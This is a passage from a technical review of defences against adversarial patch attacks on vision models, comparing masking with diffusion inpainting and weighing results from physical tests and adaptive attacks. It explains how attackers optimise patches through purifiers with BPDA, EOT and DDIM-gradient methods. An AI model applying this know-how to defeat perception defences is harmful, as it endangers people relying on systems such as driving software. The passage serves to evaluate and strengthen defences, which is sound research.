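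The explanation is less convincing for defences that look for departures from natural images. The dog patches for Faster R-CNN were further from clean images, with FID scores of 156 to 159, compared with 91 to 127 for the abstract patches. A method that flags anything unlike a clean photograph should therefore find the dog patches more easily, but DIFFender didn't. FID compares whole sets of features and may not capture whether a generator can redraw the patch consistently, which is what matters here.

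#### Retraining on more varied patches

If defences fail because patches are unfamiliar, training on more kinds of patch should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, a detector with an added "patch" class, on 60% of their dataset. They excluded two clothing attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, from training to test the defences on unseen patches. AP@0.5 rose in all 21 combinations of defence and attack, by 15.09 points on average.

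Gains varied widely around the average. The median gain was 8 points, and the largest came from SAC against AdvCloak, where AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29. NAPGuard gained 14 points against DM-NAP. Adversarial YOLO gained only 4 points against AdvCloak, which left its AP at 22.36.

The choice of training patches made a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on the much smaller APRICOT set, its AP against AdvCloak fell from 52.21 to 43.85. Retraining it on their own set raised the AP to 73.16.

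Defences that learn from example patches can be retrained, but NutNet uses no such examples. DIFFender uses eight, and Kang and colleagues don't report testing it with naturalistic patches among those eight.

### Printed patches in front of a camera

A printed patch loses some colour and detail, and the camera films it from changing positions. Kang and colleagues placed stickers on objects from ten ImageNet categories and classified the camera frames with Inception-v3. The table gives accuracy in percent over 256 frames per setting.

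| Setting | No defence | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 28.9 | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Turned sideways, 15° | 34.8 | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Turned sideways, 30° | 41.8 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| Tilted, 15° | 36.7 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| Distance varied | 35.9 | 62.1 | 73.8 |

DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% head-on and stayed above 73% in every setting. The patch worked best when it faced the camera. Frames of the same object resemble one another, so 256 frames carry less information than 256 separate photographs, and the differences between DIFFender's five scores may be chance. Its lead over Jedi, from 11 to 19 percentage points, is less likely to be chance. These figures cover only abstract patches. Kang and colleagues show example images of natural-looking stickers, the harder case in the digital tests, but give no accuracy for them.

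Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90° to 90° and at five levels of light, for 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Averaging over all angles therefore overstates how well a defence handles patches that face the camera. Kang and colleagues tested no angle beyond 30°, so their results can't show this difference.

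Defences that did well on pasted patches mostly did well on printed ones. LGS and NAPGuard both removed the printed patch in the examples shown. PAD was the exception. It tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, so many of the other defences overtook it.

Ma and colleagues also found PAD unreliable on camera footage, at least with YOLOv3. Their printed patch still hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 39% of indoor frames with PAD, compared with 24% with NutNet and 20% with DisPatch. Against Faster R-CNN, the patch worked in only 42% of indoor frames without a defence, and all three defences cut that to 9% or less.

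The effect of light is less clear. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences, but Lin and colleagues found the APRICOT patches much less effective in dim light. In Ma and colleagues' outdoor footage, moving from bright light to shadow made the patch more effective against YOLOv3 but slightly less effective against Faster R-CNN, where its success rate fell from 43% to 36%.

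## Does rebuilding the region beat blanking it?

Tests that keep the mask the same and change only the fill mostly favour rebuilding in image classification, by about one to five percentage points. In object detection, blanking usually does better than classical inpainting. The gain from rebuilding seems largest when the mask is large or covers the wrong pixels. Rankings of whole defences can't isolate the effect of the fill, because each defence also draws its own mask.

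### What each side has to show

Rebuilding the region is worthwhile if the model needs the content the patch hid, or if a blank would mislead it. A generator can remove the blank, but it can only guess what the patch hid.

The case for blanking is that models need much less than the whole picture. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) presents a certified defence that assumes an ordinary detector can typically still find objects once a mask has removed every adversarial pixel. The defence draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, blanks everything on one side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on what is left. For each object, at least one mask must remove the whole patch and keep most of the object. If a detector can work with large parts of the picture missing, a blank covering a few percent should do little harm, provided it doesn't cover most of an object.

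The disagreement therefore depends on how much accuracy a model loses when a perfect mask removes the patch and a plain colour fills the hole. A better fill could recover at most that loss.

### The loss with a perfect mask

Xu and colleagues measured this loss by giving their mean-colour fill the patch's true mask. The table compares the results with those from PatchZero's own mask, under attacks that ignored the defence. The first four rows show accuracy in percent, and the last shows AP@0.5.

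| Test | Attack | No attack, no defence | Perfect mask | PatchZero's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% patch | Masked PGD | 81.6 | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet, 2% patch | Masked CW | 81.6 | 81.4 | 74.2 |
| RESISC-45, 9% patch | Masked PGD | 92.9 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| RESISC-45, 9% patch | Masked AutoPGD | 92.9 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 120 × 120 patch | Masked PGD | 76.4 | 68.8 | 66.1 |

On ImageNet, blanking exactly the right pixels lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so even a perfect generator could have improved accuracy very little. Errors in PatchZero's mask lowered it by another six or seven points. For patches this small, better localization would help far more than a better fill.

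The result is different for the aerial photographs of RESISC-45, where the patch covered 9% of the image. Even with a perfect mask, accuracy was 5.1 points below the clean level, and PatchZero's mask errors lowered it by only another 0.3 points under Masked PGD. In the detection test, the perfect mask lowered AP@0.5 by 7.6 points and the mask errors lowered it by another 2.7. The losses with a perfect mask leave room for a better fill, but they don't show how much a generator could recover. Part of each loss comes from the grey square itself, which a generator can remove, and part comes from missing content, which it would have to predict.

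On video, a perfect mask lowered accuracy from 94.55% to 91.58% for patches covering 5% of the frame, but only to 93.07% for patches covering 10%. The drops were six and three of the 202 clips, so the smaller loss for the larger patch is probably due to chance.

Blanking is less likely to work for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, because the model must also label the hidden pixels and can infer their labels only from the surrounding image. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a defence that masks columns of the image and then inpaints them, a step known as demasking.

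### The same defence with two fills

Kang and colleagues ran DIFFender once with its normal repainting step and once with the masked pixels set to zero instead. The table shows the percentage accuracy on their 512 ImageNet images.

| Images | Inception-v3, blanked | Inception-v3, repainted | Swin-S, blanked | Swin-S, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| AdvP | 84.0 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
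| LaVAN | 66.8 | 71.9 | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| GDPA | 69.5 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| RHDE | 48.0 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 |

Repainting the region did better than blanking it in all ten comparisons, by four to six percentage points on Inception-v3 and one to five on Swin-S. A gain of 5.1 points is 26 images out of 512. Any single small gain could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect because all ten gains were in the same direction.

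Kang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to recovered content and partly to the randomness of repainting. The randomness could have raised the AdvP and LaVAN scores, because those attacks were optimised through the defence. It can't explain the gains against GDPA and RHDE, which did not account for the defence. On Inception-v3, the gains against these two attacks were the largest, at 5.5 points each.

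Results on unattacked images suggest another explanation. These images contain no patch, so every pixel DIFFender masks is a false alarm, yet repainting still gained 5.1 points on both classifiers. Here the generator only repairs damage the defence caused. Some of the gain under attack probably comes from the same kind of repair, since DIFFender deliberately widens its mask beyond the patch and may also mask other parts of the scene.

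On Swin-S, the blanked version was more accurate under AdvP (92.2%) than with no attack (88.7%). This may be because the search selects parts of the object when there is no patch to find, as Hayes's saliency maps did.

Repainting also accounts for most of DIFFender's lead over SAC in this test. With blanking instead of repainting, DIFFender scored 84.0% against AdvP on Inception-v3, almost the same as SAC's 84.2%. Against LaVAN it scored 66.8% to SAC's 65.2%, so repainting accounted for 5.1 points of its 6.7-point lead. SAC, which only blanks, was the most accurate of the three on unattacked images, at 92.8%, apparently because it raises fewer false alarms and so damages those images less.

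The comparison also favours repainting because DIFFender tunes its prompts for masks that lead to a good repainted image. A slightly oversized mask does little harm if a generator fills it, but a designer who intended to blank the region would probably tune for a tighter one. The 4.3-point gain over AdvP therefore measures the benefit of repainting with DIFFender's masks, and it might be smaller with masks made for blanking.

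### DiffPAD's smaller gain

DiffPAD gives a smaller estimate of the gain from rebuilding. Fu and colleagues tested the defence without its inpainting step and, separately, with an older formula for guiding the diffusion model, based on singular value decomposition. The attackers ignored the defence when making their patches, so the randomness of the fill gave no protection in these tests.

| Version | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
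|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch masked, no inpainting | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Inpainted, standard formula | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Inpainted, older formula | 82.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| No attack, no defence | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

Inpainting added 1.6 and 2.1 points over blanking on ConvNeXt. On Swin-V2 the result was close to a tie, with inpainting adding 0.9 under AdvP and losing 0.7 under LaVAN. The two inpainting formulas differ from each other by up to half a point, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary for reasons other than the choice between filling and blanking.

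Inpainting had little room to improve accuracy, because ConvNeXt was already within four points of its undefended clean accuracy with the patch masked and the hole left unfilled. It recovered about half of that gap. DiffPAD also repaints a single square window that overlaps the patch closely, so it has fewer wrongly flagged areas to repair than a defence that can mark any part of the image. That may be why its gain is smaller than DIFFender's, though the classifiers also differ.

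### The 16% gain from Image Resurfacing

Sharma and colleagues report that inpainting improved the accuracy of Image Resurfacing by 16% over leaving the flagged blocks at zero. They tested ten patches and the unattacked images, and inpainting helped against every patch. The 16% figure is hard to compare with the others.

The metric is top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's three most confident guesses. The other classification results here use the single best guess. The 16% is also probably relative, because the paper's main results are. For instance, its "34% increase" in top-3 accuracy is a rise from 61.4% to 82.5%, or 21 percentage points.

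The 16% gain from inpainting could be relative or in percentage points. If the final 82.5% also applies to the inpainting test, a relative gain means the version without inpainting scored about 71%, so inpainting added about 11 points. A gain of 16 percentage points means that version scored about 66.5%, only five points better than no defence.

Even 11 points would be a larger gain than DIFFender's, and it would come from a much simpler generator. The blanks were probably unusually harmful. A block that loses only its red values can turn bright cyan. The blocks also cover clean pixels around the patch, and the outlier rule flags some detailed areas that have no patch. A defence with a tight mask and a neutral fill would gain less from rebuilding.

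### Detectors and black squares

The evidence from object detection favours blanking. *PAD* (2024) describes a test that kept the defence's masks but replaced its black fill with coherence transport, the classical inpainting method used in Jedi. Coherence transport did better in some cases, but black did better in most. Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of erasing patches and found that simple ones such as black filling are generally effective.

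These results fit the premise of *ObjectSeeker*, since a detector can often recognise a person from the parts around a small black square. Like blanking, classical inpainting can't restore a missing arm or shirt pattern, so it does little more than hide the square.

A diffusion model might do better than coherence transport, but the test in *PAD* didn't include one. DisPatch narrowly beats PAD against hiding attacks, but the two defences also use different masks, so that result doesn't settle the question. For detectors, the evidence so far favours filling the region with black as the default over classical inpainting, but leaves the comparison with diffusion models open.

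### Visual quality and correct predictions

Rebuilding has a much clearer advantage in how the repaired image looks. Fu and colleagues measured PSNR between each repaired image and the clean original. For AdvP patches, the table lists PSNR in decibels and the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, PSNR | ConvNeXt, accuracy | Swin-V2, PSNR | Swin-V2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
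| None | 21.25 | 4.7 | 22.26 | 0.5 |
| SAC | 19.63 | 79.8 | 19.42 | 81.1 |
| Jedi | 22.77 | 80.3 | 22.95 | 79.5 |
| DiffPAD | 26.38 | 82.3 | 27.43 | 82.1 |

Measured by PSNR, SAC's images are further from the originals than the attacked images are, yet SAC raises Swin-V2's accuracy from 0.5% to 81.1%. Jedi's PSNR is more than 3 dB higher than SAC's, but Swin-V2 is less accurate with Jedi than with SAC. DiffPAD leads on both measures, by about 7 to 8 dB in PSNR over SAC but by only one to three points in accuracy.

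The low score for SAC comes largely from its choice of colour. Suppose a photograph's pixels have mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ, and the defence fills a region with a constant colour c. The average squared error in that region is

E[(x − c)²] = (c − μ)² + σ²

With μ = 0.45 and σ = 0.25, black (c = 0) gives 0.265 and the mean colour (c = 0.45) gives 0.0625. A patch of random pixels spread evenly from 0 to 1 adds its own variance of 0.083 and gives 0.148. If the region covers 5% of the image and the rest is untouched, the PSNR follows by multiplying each value by 0.05:

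| Content of the 5% region | Mean squared error, whole image | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Black square | 0.0133 | 18.8 dB |
| Random patch, no defence | 0.0074 | 21.3 dB |
| Mean-colour square | 0.0031 | 25.1 dB |

The first two values are close to what Fu and colleagues measured for SAC and for undefended images. The third suggests that a well-placed grey square could come within one to three decibels of DiffPAD without restoring any of the scene. This is only an estimate, since real photographs and masks vary, but it shows that a PSNR gap between a black fill and a generated one is a poor measure of how much real content the generator recovered.

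PSNR also gives every pixel equal weight, while a classifier doesn't. A generator that paints a large area of sky slightly too dark lowers PSNR without affecting the label. One that replaces a distinctive wheel with a plain one may barely change PSNR, but it could change the label if the wheel identified the car. Accuracy is therefore the better measure when the goal is a correct label. PSNR matters more when a person will look at the repaired image or another program will store it.

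### What goes wrong inside the filled region

Leftover patch pixels are a problem for both blanking and inpainting, but more so for inpainting because it can spread their colours. Fu and colleagues found that SAC seldom marks clean areas as patch but often misses part of the patch.

Blur and distortion affect only methods that alter or fill the picture. Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure blurs the whole image without erasing the patch, so traces of the attack mix with the real object's features. They also found that Jedi's inpainting can distort the region it fills, adding cues that interfere with recognition.

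With blanking, the opposite risk is that the model mistakes the clean, sharp-edged shape for an object, as the detector did with SAC's black areas. Filling with a colour close to the surroundings would make this less likely, but the DIFFender, DiffPAD and Image Resurfacing experiments compare a blank only with a generated fill and don't compare different blank colours.

Unlike blanking, rebuilding can add invented detail to the image. Fu and colleagues obtained two different fills for the same attacked face. They can't both match the hidden skin exactly, so at least one contained invented detail. The label was still right, either because the uncovered part of the face was enough or because the invented detail was close enough. Kang and colleagues praise DIFFender's recovery of tree branches behind a patch, but branches are an easy case because almost any plausible pattern of them will do.

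Invented content is a more serious problem when it removes an object from the image. DIFFender's infrared tests come closest to measuring this. When Wei and colleagues gave the infrared style vector only to the repainting step, the share of pedestrians that YOLOv3 missed without any attack fell from 22.7% to 14.8%. If nothing else differed between the two versions, YOLOv3 had missed about ten of the 128 pedestrians because of what the generator painted.

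A similar failure could happen on a road. Suppose a patch completely covers a distant cyclist. With a black fill, the detector misses the cyclist, but the image still shows that something is missing. If only road and sky surround the hole, a good generator would extend them across it. The detector would then receive a clean picture of an empty road, and nothing in the image would prompt the rest of the system to slow down. A designer can reduce this risk by passing the mask along with the repaired image, so that the driving software can treat the filled pixels as a guess.

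### Convolutional networks and transformers

In DiffPAD's main test, Jedi was the second-best defence on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and SAC was second-best on the transformer Swin-V2. Fu and colleagues conjecture that which fill works better depends on the architecture. In a transformer, every part of the image can influence every other part, so the network can compensate for a blank with context from elsewhere. A convolutional network depends more on local detail, so it does better when the fill blends the patch region with its surroundings, as Jedi's does.

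The fill comparisons partly support the conjecture. DiffPAD's inpainting gained more on ConvNeXt than on Swin-V2. Averaged over the four attacks, DIFFender's repainting gained 5.1 points on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and 2.8 on Swin-S, a transformer. But on unattacked images it gained 5.1 points on both, which the conjecture doesn't predict.

Convolutional networks may simply be more sensitive to any alteration, including repainting. Kang and colleagues tuned DIFFender's prompts on Inception-v3 and then tested the defence on two more classifiers. On unattacked images, the full defence with repainting cost these amounts of accuracy:

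| Classifier | Type | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 16.4 |
| Swin-S | transformer | 6.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | transformer | 9.0 |

ResNet-50 lost far more than the others even though the generator had filled every hole. The same pattern appeared when Fu and colleagues passed DiffPAD's blurred restoration directly to the classifier, where Swin-V2 scored 2.2 points higher than ConvNeXt under both attacks. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because there were only two networks of each type and Inception-v3 was slightly ahead of ViT-B-16.

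The size of the blank also matters, whatever the architecture. In Xu and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, lost only 0.2 points to a perfect 2% mask. Training could matter too, since a model fine-tuned on images with random black blocks, as Liu and colleagues suggest, should tolerate a blank better. Comparing the two fills on one classifier before and after such training would help separate the effects of training and architecture.

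## Does the defence survive attacks run through the purifier?

Blanking or repainting the masked region does not help if the mask misses the patch, and an attacker with a copy of the defence can use its gradients to optimise a patch that the mask will miss. The earliest patch defences lost nearly all their effectiveness once attackers took them into account.

### How the first defences fell

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked Digital Watermarking and LGS on ImageNet. They define robust accuracy by the worst patch p at the worst location l:

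robust accuracy = E[ min over p and l of 1{ f(g(A(x, p, l))) = y } ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x, g is the purifier, f is the classifier, and 1{·} equals 1 if f predicts the correct label y and 0 otherwise. No experiment can try every patch, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and how loose the bound is depends on the attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

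| Defence | Attacker | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | ignores the defence | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | optimises through it | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital Watermarking | optimises through it | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Chiang and colleagues came close to the figures in the original papers when the attacker ignored the defence, so a faulty copy of the defences probably doesn't explain the collapse. They also used the original classifiers and put patches only in the corners of the image, which favours the defence.

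Chiang and colleagues attacked the two defences with different gradients. For Digital Watermarking, they used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the defence in the backward pass. For LGS, they differentiated directly through the smoothing formula and ignored the block-selection steps, which have no useful gradient. Naseer and colleagues had reported that LGS resisted BPDA, so their conclusion depended on the gradient used in their attack.

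The same thing happened with object detectors. Liu and colleagues attacked several simple defences with the identity function as the stand-in. Against 100 × 100 patches on COCO, the detector's AP@0.5 fell from 35.2% to 15.9% with LGS and from 37.2% to 18.0% with JPEG compression. The undefended detector scored 14.4%. JPEG compression had restored ConvNeXt to 74.9% in the DiffPAD tests, where the attacker didn't know about the defence.

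According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), these failures prompted many of the certified defences that followed. The earliest, by Chiang and colleagues, lets every pixel under a possible patch range from 0 to 1, computes the range of values that each unit in the network could then take, and checks whether the correct label still scores highest. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that no cleverer attack can break.

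### Three routes through a purifier

A purifier computes g(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ r, where M is the mask and r the fill. If the attacker changes patch pixel j slightly, the loss changes at the rate

∂L/∂xⱼ = (1 − Mⱼ) · Gⱼ + Σᵢ Gᵢ · (rᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂Mᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ Mᵢ · Gᵢ · ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ

where Gᵢ is the downstream model's gradient at pixel i of the repaired image. Each term is a separate route for the attack:

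- Leakage, (1 − Mⱼ) · Gⱼ, covers pixels that the mask misses and that reach the model directly.
- Localization, the sum with ∂Mᵢ/∂xⱼ, covers changes to the mask itself.
- Restoration, the sum with ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ, covers changes to the content of the fill.

If the mask covers the whole patch, the leakage term is zero. The restoration term is also zero, because a constant fill is fixed and an inpainted fill depends only on pixels outside the mask. The hard threshold makes the remaining term, localization, zero almost everywhere, so inpainting gives the attacker no more gradient than blanking does. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the gradient gives no useful direction even though a different patch might still defeat the defence.

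Replacing the whole purifier with the identity reduces the expression to Gⱼ, as if the purifier had not removed the pixel. This gradient is nonzero but contains no information about how to escape the mask. Replacing only the threshold keeps the localization term, so the attack can use the gradient to find changes that make the patch harder to locate. The papers call both approaches BPDA, but results from one are weak evidence about the other.

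The attack also depends on which function stands in for the threshold when computing gradients. Suppose a network gives two patch pixels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 of belonging to the patch, and the cut-off is 0.5. An identity stand-in (a "straight-through estimator") has a slope of 1 at both, so it gives them equal weight in the gradient. A sigmoid of steepness 10 has a slope of 2.35 at 0.55 and 0.07 at 0.99, so it directs the attack towards the pixel closer to the cut-off. Xu and colleagues consider the identity the weaker choice. They seem right when some pixels are near the threshold. But if the network is confident everywhere, a steep sigmoid gives almost no gradient and the identity may do better, so a careful attacker would try both.

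### PatchZero and SAC under their own attacks

Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero using the sigmoid, with 100 steps on images and 20 on video. Liu and colleagues attacked SAC using the identity function as a stand-in at its thresholds, with 200 steps. Classification scores are accuracy and detection scores are AP@0.5, both in percent.

| Defence and test | Attack | Ignores the defence | Through the defence |
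|---|---|---|---|
| PatchZero, ImageNet | Masked PGD | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet | Masked AutoPGD | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45 | Masked PGD | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45 | Masked AutoPGD | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| PatchZero, Pascal VOC | Masked PGD | 66.1 | 60.0 |
| SAC, COCO, 100 × 100 | PGD | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| SAC, xView, 100 × 100 | PGD | 23.2 | 22.1 |

PatchZero's worst result is on ImageNet under Masked PGD, where its accuracy fell 20 points to 55.5%. It lost only seven points under Masked AutoPGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Different pixel budgets probably explain the reversal. Masked PGD could set pixels to any value between 0 and 1, as a printed sticker can, but Masked AutoPGD could not, so the Masked PGD result is more relevant. Xu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for an adaptive version of masked Carlini-Wagner, the attack that was most effective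 against PatchZero when the attacker ignored the defence.

On RESISC-45, the share of patch pixels that PatchZero's detector found fell from 99.8% to 98.8% when Masked AutoPGD took the defence into account. A patch in this dataset has about 5,900 pixels, so the average number left exposed rose from about 12 to about 70. If the detector had missed whole patches, the extra 1% of pixels missed could account for roughly one image in a hundred, yet accuracy fell by 8.6 points. The attack must therefore have worked mostly by leaving a few pixels exposed in many images.

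SAC lost only one or two points, but an ablation by Liu and colleagues shows that this small loss depends heavily on how they trained SAC. The table gives AP@0.5 under adaptive attacks with 100 × 100 patches.

| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training added | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion added | 44.0 | 22.1 |

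On COCO, a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches did about as well as JPEG compression. Training it on patches optimised against it added 22 points. On xView, shape completion added more than this extra training did.

Liu and colleagues tried hard to break SAC. Approximating the search for the tolerance γ as well as the thresholds usually made their attack weaker. They then replaced the shape-completion rule with a smooth function whose gradient concentrates on the squares that form the mask, but the simpler attack still did better. They also limited how far the attacker could change each pixel, to test whether fainter patches would evade the segmenter. SAC protected the detector less well against these patches, but still much better than no defence.

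In an independent benchmark of person detectors, however, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. The difference may be partly due to the kind of patch. Liu and colleagues optimised each patch for one image, with no limit on how noisy it could be, and trained SAC on patches of that sort. The benchmark's patches are optimised to work on many images and to be smooth. SAC missed many unfamiliar patches even when the attackers ignored it, so it probably resists adaptive attacks only when the patches resemble those it was trained on.

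PAD also stayed fairly robust in the same test, which Zheng and colleagues credit to its large segmentation model and its use of differences in meaning between regions. They bypassed LGS by adding smoothness to the attacker's objective. Jedi, which looks for high entropy, and Zmask, which looks for abnormally strong activations inside the network, were harder to bypass. Most patches share these properties, and according to Zheng and colleagues, an attacker can suppress them only by weakening the patch.

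The evidence on Jedi conflicts, since it collapsed against LaVAN in DIFFender's adaptive tests. The evaluations used different tasks and attacks. The weak part in DIFFender's tests may have been Jedi's autoencoder rather than its entropy test, but an attacker can succeed without defeating the part that a defence's designers consider most robust.

### DIFFender and DiffPAD

Kang and colleagues attacked DIFFender with 100-step BPDA, using straight-through estimators at the thresholds and EOT for the diffusion model's randomness. This attack is more complete than one that only approximates the purifier's gradient with the identity, and DIFFender's 88.3% accuracy against AdvP on Inception-v3 was measured under it.

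The rival defences' scores help show how strong the attack was. In the same tests, LGS kept more than 50% accuracy on Inception-v3 with patches covering 5% of the image. Chiang and colleagues had already reduced LGS to 3% accuracy with patches covering 4%. Random placement and a different patch objective may explain some of the gap, but it is very large. An attack this weak against LGS probably didn't find the worst patch for the new, more complicated defence either.

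Fu and colleagues report accuracies of 90.0% and 88.3% for DiffPAD in the adaptive tests. Part of DiffPAD's lead could come from a weaker attack, because their identity attack was simpler than the one on DIFFender, which also went through the thresholds. They took the rivals' scores from the DIFFender paper, so the doubt about how strong the DIFFender team's attack was applies to those scores too.

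Zheng and colleagues tested DIFFender independently and found that adaptive attacks weakened it less than they weakened NutNet, the other generative defence in the benchmark. They attribute this to the diffusion model's randomness. DIFFender isn't necessarily the better defence, though, because NutNet was 20 points ahead when the attacker ignored the defence, so it could lose much more than DIFFender and still score higher.

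### Why the identity is a poor guide to diffusion purifiers

Most research on attacking diffusion purifiers concerns faint noise spread over the whole image, and opinion on one such attack has shifted. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes BPDA with the identity, combined with EOT, as the strongest known attack on defences that process the input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list the same attack as ineffective against diffusion purifiers and say it relies on an identity-function assumption.

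The likely reason is that two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Rounding a pixel to the nearest 0.1 moves it by at most 0.05. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, but over larger changes its output rises at about the same rate as the input, so the identity is a good stand-in. A successful purifier, however, turns a clean image and its attacked copy into nearly the same output, so its output hardly changes along the attacker's direction. The identity is a poor stand-in here because it keeps exactly the changes that the purifier removes. A defence that repaints the patch is even less like the identity, so DiffPAD's survival under an identity attack is weak evidence of robustness.

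Exact gradients take a lot of memory because a computer normally has to keep the intermediate results of every denoising step. *DRIFT* (2025) reports no adaptive result for DiffPure because the gradients needed too much memory. JPEG compression, which took few enough resources to attack, scored 0% on all four classifiers in the same test. A missing result of this kind should count as unknown, because the difficulty of computing a gradient does not show whether an adversarial input exists.

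Newer attacks get round the cost by differentiating through a short, deterministic version of the diffusion process, known as DDIM sampling, and then testing the result on the real purifier. This is still a stand-in, but it resembles the purifier much more closely than the identity does. Wang and colleagues compare several such attacks:

- DiffPGD (2023) uses the DDIM gradient without averaging over random runs, which makes it weaker against randomised purifiers.
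- DiffAttack (2023) adds EOT and a loss that pushes the intermediate diffusion states off course.
- DiffHammer (2024) replaces plain averaging with a scheme borrowed from the expectation-maximisation algorithm.
- DiffBreak (2025) adds EOT and limits the change by a measure of perceived difference instead of a cap on each pixel.

The PGDTransfer attack needs only EOT and the DDIM gradient. Images optimised against one purifier and applied unchanged to eight others, with the same classifier behind them, succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. The eight included filters and JPEG compression as well as DiffPure and newer diffusion purifiers, so the average doesn't apply to each one. One was the purifier from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, a paper whose adaptive tests included identity BPDA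 with EOT.

If this kind of transfer also holds for patches, keeping a purifier's weights secret would give limited protection, because an attacker could optimise a sticker against a public copy of DIFFender and use it on a private variant. Wang and colleagues didn't test patches, though, and patch defences differ more from one another than whole-image purifiers do. SAC and NutNet, for example, find the patch in very different ways.

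### Randomness and realistic output

Proponents of diffusion defences reply that diffusion models resist attack not only because their gradients are hard to use. Wei and colleagues credit the model's inherent randomness and call DIFFender well suited to resisting adaptive attacks. The attacker can't know in advance which noise the defence will draw, so a patch that defeats one run may fail on the next.

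Randomness in the purifier slows an attack down. Projected gradient attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 1, but the gradients from single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how often the average of K runs has the right sign, and how many purifier runs an attack of 100 steps needs.

| Runs averaged, K | Right sign | Purifier runs for 100 steps |
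|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100 |
| 20 | 67% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 84% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 98% | 40,000 |

Given these numbers, whether the defence survives depends on how much compute the attacker can use. Even at K = 20 the attack moves in the right direction, and small errors partly cancel over many steps. The attacker also needs to do this computation only once, since a printed patch can go on working for months. DiffPure also draws fresh noise on every run, yet it did far worse than DIFFender under the same attacks, so randomness alone can't explain DIFFender's score.

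A more interesting argument for generative repair is that realistic output is itself hard to attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keep It Real*, using image compression models as purifiers, again against faint noise over the whole image. Some of these models come in two versions, a plain one and one trained to produce realistic pictures, which invents plausible texture where compression has removed the original. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent, under the strongest attack found for each model. The columns show the largest change allowed per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

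| Purifier | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (plain) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HiFiC (its realistic counterpart) | 11.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

The realistic version did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking isn't the cause, because the compression models are deterministic and attacks through a separate network trained to imitate each model gave the same ordering. They think realistic output keeps the image close to what the classifier was trained on, while the invented texture covers up the attack.

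The result only partly supports rebuilding. Accuracy never exceeded 8% at 16 levels, and the attacks ran for only ten steps by default, so longer ones might lower it further. Realism made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion models because testing them at scale took too many resources. They also describe a recurring problem with evaluations of those models. For example, Lee and Kim defeated DiffPure but tested their own improved version only with the attack that had beaten the original.

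It is uncertain how far the result carries over to patches. In a compression model, every part of the output depends on pixels the attacker has changed, so realistic texture can hide the attack anywhere. In a patch defence whose mask covers the whole patch, the generator never receives the attacker's pixels, and a blank fill blocks them as well as a realistic one. Realism would help mainly when the mask misses part of the patch or covers clean content.

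### Attacks on localization and attacks on restoration

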